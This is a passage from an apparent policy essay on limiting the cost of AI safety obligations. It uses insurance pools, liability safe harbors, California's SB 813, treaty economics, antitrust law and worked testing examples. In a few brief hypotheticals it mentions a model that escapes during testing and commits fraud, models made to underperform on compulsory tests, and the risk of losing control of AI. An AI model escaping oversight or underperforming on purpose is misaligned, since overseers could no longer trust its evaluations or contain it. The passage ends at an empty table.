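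A small pool also reduces the variation in members' bills less than a large one. If members' losses are equally variable and independent, sharing them equally among 95 members reduces the typical variation in each one's yearly bill to about 10% of what it would face alone. With five members the figure is 45%, and with three it is 58%. But AI developers use similar methods, so one flaw could affect several of them. If the correlation between their losses were 0.5, five members would reduce the variation to 77% and 95 members only to 71%, so adding more members would help very little.

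Members of a small compensation pool have more reason to watch one another. Suppose a $10 million inspection program would prevent $60 million a year in expected claims on the pool. If 95 members shared claims equally, each would save about $630,000 a year, so none would pay for the program alone. With five members, each would save $12 million, enough for any one of them to justify paying the whole cost.

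AI developers would find it harder than power companies to act on that interest, because developers compete directly and keep their methods secret from each other. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that developers who share safety information directly may break antitrust law and would need a third party between them. An AI mutual could employ inspectors who report only whether a member has met the insurance terms. The mutual would also need some protection from the members who own it, since in a pool of three, two members with weak safeguards could outvote the third.

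The members might also all be unable to pay after a catastrophe, because customers could abandon AI products or a government could halt every developer's models, cutting all the members' revenue at once. Paying in advance would keep money available even if the industry collapsed. Five developers that each paid $260 million a year would have $13 billion after ten years, before interest. But the pool would offer little protection in its first years, and developers couldn't use the money for anything else in the meantime.

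National pools also have a gap when AI harm crosses borders. Tran points out that courts in different countries disagree about which law applies and how much compensation is due. An American cap would not necessarily bind a foreign court, so a developer could use up its protection at home and still face claims abroad. The American pool also might not cover foreign victims.

### Protection from claims over misuse

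Ball would remove one kind of liability for developers that accept private oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, pass its certification and undergo an audit every year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for damages under tort law, the ordinary law of civil wrongs.

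The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a model that escaped during testing. The private body could withdraw protection from developers that broke its standards.

Ball compares AI developers with telephone and electricity companies, which do not owe damages when customers use their services to commit crimes. He also argues that juries with no AI expertise would set unpredictable standards, and that victims tend to sue the richest company involved rather than the one most at fault. He notes that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal vaccine injury program. That comparison supports a compensation fund more than it supports Ball's plan, which does not include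 one.

Kierans and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear power. A nuclear operator that fails to take adequate security measures remains liable for harm that third parties cause as a result, and they think AI companies should similarly answer for misuse. The case for liability depends largely on whether the developer can prevent the harm. A telephone company can do little about a fraudulent call, but an AI company that runs its own models can monitor requests and refuse dangerous ones. Ball includes such monitoring among the safeguards he wants to encourage.

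The protection could leave victims with larger losses than a high cap would. If criminals with $1 million used a certified model to cause $400 million of damage, the victims could lose $399 million even if the developer had been ordinarily negligent. Ball suggests an optional limit, such as $500 million in property damage, above which the protection would weaken or disappear. The developer could then still be liable for the largest disasters, but it would owe nothing for a $499 million loss and might owe the full amount for a $501 million one.

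Ball's proposal also includes a form of shared responsibility. If the government finds that a private body has neglected its duties, it can revoke the body's license, and every developer under that body loses its protection. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But with so few developers, one private body might oversee most of the industry, and the government might hesitate to remove all those developers' protection at once.

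### What California kept of the idea

California's SB 813 began with a similar exchange. Its March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harm from AI that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his framework.

By May, legislators had weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection among the provisions of the January 2026 version. The industry group TechNet, which opposed the bill, complained that it lacked clear incentives.

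Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It keeps state-approved private auditors, now called independent verification organizations, but does not require any developer to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

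The law firm analysis *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (Mondaq, 2026) says the exact meaning of that phrase is unclear but courts may count an audit in a company's favor. Suppose a developer faces a $100 million claim that it has a 40% chance of losing. The original immunity would have cut its expected cost from $40 million to nothing. Under the signed law, it could still lose $100 million, and an audit would change only the odds of losing, by an amount not yet known. An audit that found problems the developer never fixed might even help the plaintiff.

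SB 813 may do more to limit the direct cost of audits. It directs the state to avoid duplicate work where practicable, including by accepting audits that developers have already commissioned to meet similar requirements. An executive order of September 18 moved the state's deadline for setting the criteria for approving auditors from January 2028 to May 1, 2027. It also calls for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on placing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies.

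## Does capping the cost bring more developers and countries in?

A cost cap can bring in a developer or country that wants a shared safety regime but can't risk the highest possible cost. It does much less for one that would rather stay outside and let others follow the rules. In the standard economic model of treaties, making membership cheaper can even reduce the number of members. Real cases don't show whether caps increase participation, because treaties and AI regimes have changed several things at once, and the best-known proposal for a price ceiling in a treaty never took effect.

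### Why ambitious agreements hold few members

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. A country joins or leaves as it likes, so an agreement lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives a simple version of the model. Each country decides how much pollution to cut, and its net benefit is

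ωQ − cq²/2

where

- Q is the total cut by all countries, and q is the country's own cut;
- ω is what the country gains from each unit cut, whoever makes it;
- c measures how fast its own costs rise.

A country acting alone considers only its own gain and cuts ω/c. Members of an agreement also consider one another's gains, so if there are k members, each cuts k times as much.

Now let one member leave. Its own cut drops from k steps to one. The other k − 1 members each cut one step less, because they have one fewer partner to consider. The total falls by 2(k − 1) steps, and each is worth ω²/c to the country that left. In return it saves (k² − 1)/2 times ω²/c in costs. Staying pays only if

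2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

and this holds only up to k = 3. Every new member raises what all the others must do, and the cost of doing it rises with the square of the effort. The harm a country suffers when it leaves rises only in proportion.

In FAO's example of ten countries, an agreement among three achieves about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring. Larger agreements can form under other cost and benefit curves, but when there are many countries, this happens only if cooperation would add little.

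The cost parameter c drops out of the inequality, so halving every country's costs still leaves only three members. AI developers have an extra reason to stay out, because an outsider can take customers from members as well as enjoy a safer world. But there are so few leading developers that three of the four might be most of what a regime needs, even though a regime with three of 190 countries is a failure.

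### Cheaper membership, fewer members

*A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol*, a draft paper by Karp and Zhao (2006), uses a model in which each country either makes a fixed cut in emissions or does nothing. Each cut is worth 1 to every country. The country making it has a 90% chance of bearing a cost of 4 and a 10% chance of bearing a cost of 8, for an average of 4.4. If four countries made cuts, each would gain only 4, so an agreement needs five members. None of the five leaves, because the other four would then stop making cuts.

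Suppose the members can now let anyone with a cost of 8 pay a fine instead of acting. They share the money equally, and they set the fine after they know who has joined. The average cost falls, so four members are enough to make acting worthwhile. The fifth leaves because it can do so without ending the agreement. With ten countries in the world, the total expected gain falls from 28 to 21.6. Resources for the Future's *Cap and Trade with a Safety Valve in the Next Climate Agreement* (2009) summarizes later work by Karp, which similarly found that permit trading generally leads to smaller agreements, with or without a price ceiling.

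Karp and Zhao get the opposite result by changing only the timing, so that the treaty fixes the fine before countries decide whether to join. Members still share the fine money equally, so a country that pays a fine F in a group of M members gets F/M back. Its net payment is F(1 − 1/M), which grows as the group grows. If a cut costs a country 4 and gains it 1, the country makes the cut only if the net fine is at least 3.

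| Fine | Members needed before anyone cuts |
|---|---|
| 3.75 | 5 |
| 3.50 | 7 |
| 3.34 | 10 |

With a fine of 3.50 and seven members, one departure brings the net fine down to 2.92, and all the cuts stop. Each of the seven therefore has a reason to stay. A lower fine makes membership cheaper and, in this model, also makes the group larger. (The numbers ignore the small share of the money that the model loses to administration.)

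This works only within narrow limits. At a fine of 3.30, even in a group of ten, every member would pay rather than cut emissions. It is also always possible that no country joins, because none wants to be the only member. The result disappears if the money leaves the group, because the net fine then no longer depends on who has joined. *International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Zhao 2010) concludes that an ordinary safety valve and this kind of escape clause work almost identically once membership is settled, but affect the decision to join very differently.

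Governments and AI companies probably don't calculate so precisely whether one departure would make the rest give up. Karp and Zhao don't expect such a simple change to solve the free-rider problem. But their model does give one practical reason to spend ceiling payments on something only members can use, such as a shared testing center.

### When the worst bill keeps a developer out

The treaty models leave out budgets. A company may want to join but be unable to survive the most expensive outcome, and a ceiling can help by lowering its bill in that case. In the earlier example of 100 units of testing, a developer pays $15 million if testing is expensive, or $11.25 million with a $150,000 ceiling that lets it skip half the tests.

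Three developers want to join. A can bear a bill of at most $10 million, B $12 million and C $20 million. Without the ceiling, only C joins, and the regime gets 100 units whether testing is cheap or expensive. With the ceiling, B joins too, and the regime gets 200 units if testing is cheap and still gets 100 if it is expensive.

That result depends on the budgets. The table shows the total units of testing in the cheap case and then the expensive one.

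| What A, B and C can bear | Without ceiling | With ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $10m, $12m, $20m | 100, 100 | 200, 100 |
| $10m, $11m, $20m | 100, 100 | 100, 50 |
| $10m, $16m, $20m | 200, 200 | 200, 100 |
| $12m, $16m, $20m | 200, 200 | 300, 150 |

The ceiling brings in new members only if the most some developer can afford is between $11.25 million and $15 million. If B can afford only $11 million, the ceiling attracts nobody, and C does half as much testing in the expensive case. If B can afford $16 million, it would have joined anyway, and the ceiling only excuses it from tests. To avoid losing tests in the expensive case, the ceiling must attract at least as many developers as would have joined without it.

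A lower ceiling can bring in more developers. At $126,000 a unit, each developer's bill is just under $10 million at worst, so all three of the original developers join. Together they do 300 units of testing if it is cheap and 126 if it is expensive. But in the expensive case C does only 42 units, when it would have done all 100 without a ceiling. If C has the most dangerous model, testing the other two developers' models is a poor substitute for the 58 units C no longer does.

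The example also assumes that outsiders do no testing. If A and B would each do 40 units as outsiders, the total without a ceiling is 180 in both cases. The $150,000 ceiling raises the total to 240 when testing is cheap and lowers it to 140 when testing is expensive. Most leading developers already test their models, so a regulator would have to count only the testing that membership adds.

Whether a developer joins depends on the costs it fears as well as its budget. If all three developers think testing might cost ten times as much as in the cheap case, full compliance could cost $50 million, and none of them joins without a ceiling. With the ceiling, the bill in that case is $13.9 million, which C can afford but B can't.

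### Kyoto, where cost was half of the objection

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialized countries. Estimates of the cost of compliance ran from $5.5 billion to $200 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* (2004). American economists proposed price ceilings partly to get the treaty through the Senate. *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy* (Jacoby and Ellerman, 2002) describes a domestic ceiling of $25 per ton of carbon and an international one of about $50. Under the international one, countries could pay for their excess emissions, and the money would buy extra cuts in the treaty's next period.

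Most estimates put the carbon price needed to meet the Kyoto targets between $50 and over $200 a ton, so many countries would probably have paid the ceiling price. The ceiling would have made the cost of the treaty lower as well as more predictable. Nobody found out whether it would have won over the Senate, because President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001 and the proposals lapsed.

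Cost was only part of the American objection. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that lacked either meaningful participation by major developing countries or a reasonable balance of costs and benefits, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Practical Climate Change Policy*. Bush gave both reasons too. A price ceiling would have addressed the complaint about cost and limited how much more American firms paid than Chinese ones, but it would not have put any obligation on China. American AI developers who worry about Chinese rivals could object to a safety rule with capped costs for the same reason.

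The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention, whose targets were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service attributes the ratification at least partly to a belief that large emissions cuts would cost little or nothing. So a treaty with almost no cost risk brought the United States in, but the country then missed its target and faced no penalty.

Existing members can also refuse to make a treaty cheaper for a newcomer. At talks in The Hague in 2000, the EU blocked American proposals to allow unrestricted permit trading and to give credit for carbon stored in forests and soils. Both would have reduced the cost to the United States.

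Canada is the better example of a member leaving because of cost. It ratified Kyoto in 2002, its emissions then rose far above its target, and in December 2011 it announced that it was leaving. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion, largely on credits from abroad. That was the government's own estimate, and because the government wanted to leave, it had a reason to give a high figure. Kent also complained that the treaty didn't bind the United States or China.

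A price ceiling might have lowered Canada's bill, but Canada could still have left rather than pay it. In *A Proposal for the Design of the Successor to the Kyoto Protocol*, Karp and Zhao (2008) argue that a fixed penalty is easier to enforce than an emissions target because it replaces an unusual duty with an ordinary international debt. As an alternative, they suggest letting other members restrict trade with a country that uses the escape clause, which makes payment less voluntary.

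Later proposals added a minimum carbon price. Under a plan published by Brookings (2016), a US think tank, countries could exceed their emissions targets once their carbon price reached a ceiling, but every major economy had to keep its price above a floor even if it met its target. The floor stops a country from joining with a target so loose that it doesn't have to act. A safety regime with a cost ceiling would need a similar minimum, such as a few tests that developers can't pay to skip. Otherwise, developers with easy obligations could count as members without changing anything they do.

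### What the Montreal Protocol paid for

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has ratified it. It limited costs in two ways, neither of which was a price ceiling.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra time to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals and, in 1990, set up a fund that pays the agreed additional cost of switching to alternatives. Richer countries began with $160 million for three years and promised to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money influenced their decisions, especially as both governments had asked for financial help.

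If converting a factory turned out to be unexpectedly expensive and the fund approved the cost, richer countries paid and the factory still stopped using the chemical. Under a price ceiling, the factory would have kept using it. The fund therefore gave up much less protection than a ceiling would have, but it needed donors. In an AI regime, leading developers or rich governments could similarly pay for smaller members' tests.

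The treaty has exemptions for hard cases. Members allowed continued production for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, and later for uses of the pesticide methyl bromide that had no technically and economically feasible substitute. A country had to apply for a stated quantity, and the other members had to approve it. This process protects members from extreme costs without selling exemptions to whoever can pay, though it takes time and encourages lobbying.

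The Montreal Protocol also penalized staying out by restricting trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and some products containing them. A country that refused to join could lose suppliers and customers. In Barrett's model, this directly changes the comparison between staying in and leaving, because a country that leaves no longer gets all the treaty's benefits at no cost.

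It is hard to say how much each part contributed, because the fund, the exemptions and the trade measures worked together. Substitutes also became available fairly quickly, and rich countries expected large health benefits even from their own cuts. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that paying countries' costs can help bring them into a treaty, but the evidence that a cost limit would have done so without a penalty for staying out is weak.

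### Who signed the AI commitments

The EU's Code of Practice shows more directly what AI companies object to. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright chapter an overreach. Google signed while warning that the rules could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. A ceiling on the price of safety tests would not have addressed xAI's complaint, since xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the rest. It might have reduced Meta's uncertainty a little, but Meta's objection that the Code went beyond the Act was not only about cost.

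Signing was also a much smaller decision than joining a treaty. When Meta refused to sign the Code, it gave up one recognized way to show compliance with the AI Act, but the Act still binds it. The European Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and, in the first year, some leniency if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The leniency limited the cost of starting late, but every signatory received it, so we can't tell whether it persuaded anyone to sign.

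In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that finds the accord too expensive can stop following it, which limits its financial risk without a price ceiling.

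Meta and xAI signed the accord after refusing all or part of the Code, which fits the idea that lower risk attracts more members. But other motives would also explain why they signed. The companies want good relations with the US government, and some may hope that a voluntary promise will delay a law. No company wants to be the only one absent from a White House event on safety. The accord also has no copyright chapter to object to. To learn how much low cost mattered, we would need to see the same companies choose between two agreements that differ mainly in their cost limits.

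### Chips, tax credits and promises that wait for others

Other inducements make joining more valuable or staying out worse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to advanced chips. A government would let a company build up a large concentration of these chips only if the company followed the safety rules. Countries without certified rules could not import the chips at all.

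The supply chain makes this plausible, because many steps in making advanced chips each depend on one to three companies. By comparison, the nuclear materials and equipment covered by export controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of compute, and accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the plan. Suppliers also lose sales whenever they exclude a customer. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Countries that expect to lose access also have a reason to build their own chips.

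The threat of losing chip access influences different developers than a price ceiling does. C in the example can afford full testing, so the threat could keep it in the regime without excusing it from any tests. But the threat wouldn't help A, which can't pay the $15 million, unless lenders would advance it the money because it had the chips.

A tax credit would help A and B pay. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes credits for safety research and for customers who buy certified AI services, with the customer credit set at perhaps 10% of the price. The customer credit could also influence foreign developers, because they would need certification to compete on price in the American market. Arbel also suggests giving safe developers public awards and priority in government purchasing.

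Suppose the government paid 25% of testing costs in the three-developer example. In the expensive case, each developer's bill would fall from $15 million to $11.25 million, the same as with the $150,000 ceiling. B would join, and both B and C would finish all 100 tests. The government would spend $7.5 million on them. With the ceiling, it would collect $15 million, but 100 fewer tests would be done. Unlike the ceiling, the credit doesn't limit the bill. If full testing cost $50 million, each developer would owe $37.5 million.

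Credits are also easy to misuse if companies can relabel ordinary development as safety work. Arbel acknowledges this but thinks companies have little reason to risk their reputations for a modest subsidy, since they already spend heavily on making models more capable. That argument is less convincing when the credit is large or when a research project improves both safety and capability. Credits based on completed tests would be harder to abuse than credits based on research spending.

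A commitment can also take effect only once enough others have joined. Suppose each of three developers can spend $5 million on testing, which provides added safety worth $3 million to each of the three. If two already test, the third gains $4 million by testing too but $6 million by staying out. If nobody has to test until all three sign, the third gains $4 million by signing and nothing by staying out, so it signs.

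The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States withdrew, the treaty couldn't reach this threshold without Russia, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position. Karp and Zhao's 2008 paper describes Russia's generous permit allocation as a payment for joining. A threshold below full membership gives any single country less power to hold out, but it lets some countries stay outside and bear none of the cost.

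Conditional commitments deal with rivals before the rules start and release clauses deal with them afterwards, but neither limits what testing costs. A developer like B couldn't pay $15 million even if every rival joined, so it would still need a ceiling or a subsidy.

### When competitors set the limits themselves

Governments can set a price ceiling or a common pause by law. Competing developers that privately agree on either may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices, divide markets or jointly restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists these practices as antitrust risks for American developers, along with exchanging commercially sensitive information.

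Some forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk than others. Sharing accident reports or writing common test methods leaves each company free to decide what to sell and when. A joint promise to stop training at a certain danger level restricts output, even if every company makes it for good reasons. An agreement never to pay testers more than $150,000 a unit would be worse, because the developers would be fixing the price they pay a supplier. A ceiling payment to a regulator is different because testers can still charge what they like, but developers would be wise to let the regulator set the amount.

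Felstead argues that the fear of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation even when the legal risk is small. In 2000, the two US antitrust agencies issued guidelines recognizing that competitors sometimes need to work together, but withdrew them in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows.

The possible damages are large because private plaintiffs who win American antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. If a joint pause cost customers $100 million and a court found it illegal, the developers could owe $300 million. A private agreement to limit compliance costs could therefore expose its members to antitrust damages with no fixed limit.

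Felstead wants Congress or the agencies to protect safety cooperation, partly by copying existing rules for joint research. One American law limits damages to the actual loss when a joint research venture has notified the government, which would reduce the $300 million in damages to $100 million. But the law doesn't cover agreements to restrict output beyond what the research needs, so it would help developers that run joint tests much more than those that agree to pause.

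## When does capping the cost defeat the purpose of the rule?

A cap on the cost of a safety rule can bring another developer under the rule and still leave the public less safe. The danger is greatest when the models that are expensive to test could also do the most harm. A cap can also fail because the harm is permanent, because developers plan around the cap, or because the weakened rule leads other companies to take less care. One serious objection to this case against caps is that governments tend to drop rules that nobody can afford.

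### When the expensive models are the dangerous ones

In the earlier example, a developer owes 100 units of testing, and in the high-cost case the q-th unit costs 3q thousand dollars. With a ceiling of $150,000 per unit, the developer stops after 50 units. The other 50 would have cost $11.25 million, an average of $225,000 each, so society gains from the ceiling only if they were worth less than that on average. If each was worth $200,000, society loses $10 million of safety but saves $11.25 million, a net gain of $1.25 million. At $400,000 each, it loses $20 million of safety for the same saving, a net loss of $8.75 million.

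A regulator could easily misjudge the ceiling by using the value of an average test. Suppose a test is worth $100,000 on a model that is cheap to test and $300,000 on one that is expensive to test, and the two kinds are equally common. Developers never use the ceiling on the cheap models, because even the hundredth test costs only $100,000. Every skipped test is therefore worth $300,000, and each model that uses the ceiling costs society $3.75 million. A regulator who used the average value of $200,000 would think the ceiling was a good trade.

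More dangerous models could well cost more to test and repair. A model that fails its early tests needs repairs and retesting, and a more capable model gives testers more to check and is more useful to criminals. But a high bill sometimes indicates a well-protected model, because testers may need weeks to break through strong safeguards. A shortage of testers also raises the bill, however dangerous the model is. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is largest.

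Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, studied this problem for pollution. When errors about cost and benefit are related, the advantage of a fixed price over a fixed quantity in Weitzman's formula falls by

Cov / C″

where

- Cov is the covariance of marginal benefit and marginal cost, which is positive when both tend to be higher than expected at the same time;
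- C″ is the slope of marginal cost.

When a unit costs a dollars more than expected, a firm facing a fixed price does a/C″ fewer units. If each of those units is also worth b dollars more than expected, the public loses an extra ab/C″ dollars. A fixed price compares best with a fixed quantity when every further unit is worth as much as the last. Even then, the fixed quantity does better if the value of a unit tends to rise by more than 50 cents for each extra dollar of cost.

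*A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* (Stranlund, 2015) extended the analysis to permit markets with price limits. When cost and damage are correlated, a simple tax may not be the best policy even if each unit does the same harm. So a regulator can't justify a price for skipping tests just by showing that each test is worth about the same.

One reply is to make the ceiling rise with the danger. Newell and Pizer, in *Indexed regulation*, examined a related climate policy, an emissions limit that moves with a country's economic output, and found that neither indexed nor fixed limits were better for every country. An AI regulator could use a short set of compulsory tests as its index. A model that did badly at dangerous tasks would qualify for the $150,000 ceiling. For a model that did well, the ceiling would be $400,000, which is more than even the hundredth test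 costs, so it would not reduce the developer's costs. Developers would then want their models to do badly on the compulsory tests, so outsiders would have to run those tests.

### Thresholds and permanent harm

In the $225,000 comparison, each test is a separate chance to find a flaw. Suppose instead that the tests are meant to determine whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, that this takes at least 80 units, and that the answer is worth $20 million. These numbers are invented. The table shows the high-cost case in millions of dollars.

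| Rule | Units done | Cost of testing | Value of the answer | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, no ceiling | 100 | 15.0 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 100 units, $150,000 ceiling | 50 | 3.75 | 0 | −3.75 |
| 80 units compulsory, $150,000 ceiling on the other 20 | 80 | 9.6 | 20 | 10.4 |

With an unlimited ceiling, the developer spends $3.75 million and learns nothing useful. A compulsory minimum with a price for the rest does better than either simpler rule, but only if the regulator knows where the threshold is. If getting the answer actually took 90 units, this rule would waste $9.6 million.

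Climate policy offers little reassurance about capping the cost of AI testing. *Climate Policy Design with Correlated Uncertainties in Offset Supply and Abatement Cost* models an emissions market in which a combined price floor and ceiling held down costs and roughly preserved the expected environmental outcome. Preserving an average means little in AI testing, because extra tests on one AI model don't show whether another is safe.

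The price a developer pays to skip a delay should also depend on whether anyone can undo the harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, three more months of testing would catch the flaw four times out of five, and the delay would cost $300 million. If the developer could withdraw the model after $5 billion of damage, the tests would prevent only $40 million of expected harm, so skipping them is reasonable. If the developer has published the model and the damage would reach $100 billion, the tests would prevent $800 million of expected harm. A $300 million payment to skip them would be far too low, and no later payment could reverse deaths the model had helped cause.

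Developers can suffer permanent losses too. A company that waits three months may lose customers for good, even if the regulator later finds the rule too strict and relaxes it. Irreversibility therefore favors a strict rule when the possible harm is much larger than the lost business, as it is for a pathogen. It is a much weaker reason for strict rules against harms such as a chatbot's billing mistakes, which the company can refund.

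### Developers that plan around the cap

Developers have no reason to exaggerate their costs if the ceiling is fixed, as Pizer argued, but they do if the regulator adjusts it in response to their complaints. Suppose a regulator promises to keep each developer's testing bill to at most $10 million and sets the ceiling using the costs each developer reports. A developer whose q-th test really costs 2q thousand dollars could do all 100 tests for $10 million. If it reports 3q instead, the regulator sets its ceiling at about $127,000. The developer then does 63 tests and pays the ceiling price to skip each of the other 37, for a total of about $8.7 million, which is $1.3 million less than if it had reported its true costs.

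A developer can also plan to pay for exemptions from the start without misleading anyone. Suppose it could spend $8 million on software that would lower its testing costs from the high-cost schedule to the low-cost one. Without a ceiling, the software would save it $10 million on a single model, so it would buy the software. With the $150,000 ceiling, the software would save only $6.25 million, so the developer would pay for exemptions instead. The regulator would get 50 tests from this developer instead of 100, and the developer would not have the software for its next model either.

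In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) find a similar problem with developers' beliefs about harm. In their model, one developer can release an AI system to a limited number of users, learn something about its dangers and then decide whether to release it to everyone. Developers tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society.

Making the developer pay for actual damage isn't enough to correct this. Suppose society thinks a release has a 10% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, while the developer puts the chance at 1%. The developer expects to pay $500 million, so it goes ahead if it would earn $1 billion, although society expects $5 billion of harm. The regulator could charge a tax in advance and add a correction for the developer's optimism, but it can't observe how optimistic the developer is. If it asks, the developer has a reason to exaggerate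 its worry, because a more worried developer gets a lower tax.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator instead limits the number of users in the trial, then either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. This gives the best possible outcome in the model whatever the developer believes. They assume that everyone can see the trial's results and that the developer can undo the first release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. Their result is also about hidden beliefs rather than hidden costs, so it supports compulsory testing more directly than it supports the worry about inflated bills.

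A regulator can prevent much of the gaming by announcing the ceiling before a model exists, checking costs against outside testers' invoices and limiting how many exemptions each developer can buy. A developer that plans to pay instead of testing does no harm if the ceiling is at least as high as the value of the missing tests.

### When a weak rule is worse than none

Governments can also limit costs by setting lower safety requirements. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low requirement can leave a product less safe than no requirement.

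The economic model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and invests in its performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the AI model for hospitals, then makes its own investment and sells the product. They share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety, and each pays a cost that grows with the square of its own effort. Before they start, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

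In their basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. The table shows the safety levels under these assumptions.

| Required safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 in the final product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 in the final product | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 in the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

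With no rule, the developer gets 0.25 in revenue from safety and spends 0.0625 on it, leaving 0.1875. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.40, the developer can spend nothing on safety, leave the work to the specialist, and keep half of 0.40, or 0.20. The final product meets the legal minimum but is 20% less safe than with no rule. A government that cut the requirement from 0.60 to 0.40 to save companies money would therefore get a less safe product than if it had repealed the rule.

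Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the specialist backfires whenever costs have this squared form and each company would invest in both safety and performance if there were no regulation. A requirement on the developer alone doesn't backfire. Requirements on both can even raise both companies' profits, because each can invest more without worrying that the other will take advantage. In the example, combined profit is highest in the last row of the table.

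Laufer and colleagues don't model price ceilings, and their result is a better argument against weak rules for specialists than against ceilings. Suppose the 0.40 requirement let the specialist pay 0.05 for each unit of safety it lacked. The specialist would no longer fill the whole gap, so the developer would again do best to invest 0.25, and final safety would return to 0.50. At a price of 0.10, the developer would invest only 0.10 and final safety would stay at 0.40. A low ceiling price can therefore undo the damage from a badly placed requirement.

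The frontier laws in California and New York put their main duties on developers, and in the model, rules on developers don't backfire in this way. The model also treats safety as a single number, so a specialist can always make up for what the developer left out. In practice, a hospital software company can check medical advice, but it can't remove an AI system's knowledge of pathogens. The model also leaves out competition, since it has only one company at each stage.

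### When nobody can afford the rule

The argument for caps is that governments and companies may abandon a rule when following it becomes too expensive. Los Angeles took its power plants out of the general permit market when prices soared, and Canada left the Kyoto Protocol rather than pay for its excess emissions. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own when it judged that rivals would carry on. A cap might have kept half the tests in place under a strict rule that, once suspended, protects nobody.

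AI rules may be especially easy to suspend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. It adds that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already point to the risk of falling behind. A regulator that insisted on every test in a year when testing was expensive would strengthen their case.

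The testing example shows how likely a suspension has to be for the capped rule to be better. If each test is worth $400,000, the full rule yields a net benefit of $25 million in the high-cost case, and the rule with a $150,000 ceiling yields $16.25 million. The capped rule is then better if there is more than a 35% chance that the government would otherwise suspend the rule and testing would stop. If each test is worth $200,000, the capped rule is better even if the government is certain to keep the full rule. But if testing has no value below 80 units, the capped rule is worse than a suspended one, because the developer still pays for 50 tests that have no value.

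*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a country doesn't become safer by giving up its AI rules to win a race, because racing without rules gives rivals the same dangerous capabilities and creates weaknesses that no country can control. If that is right, a government has less reason to suspend even an expensive rule. But a government may still suspend the rule if it mistakenly believes this will help, and the argument doesn't help a company that can't pay for its testing.

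The threat of suspension is therefore a good reason to limit the cost of ordinary compliance, but a weaker reason to do so by dropping the protection, because subsidies and shared testing centers can lower the same costs while keeping the tests.

### Which obligations can carry a price?

A price suits an obligation when someone can count the missing units, each missing unit matters little, and other work can make up for it. Several duties in AI safety rules nearly meet these criteria, if the regulator adds some conditions.

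| Obligation | Can a developer pay instead? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
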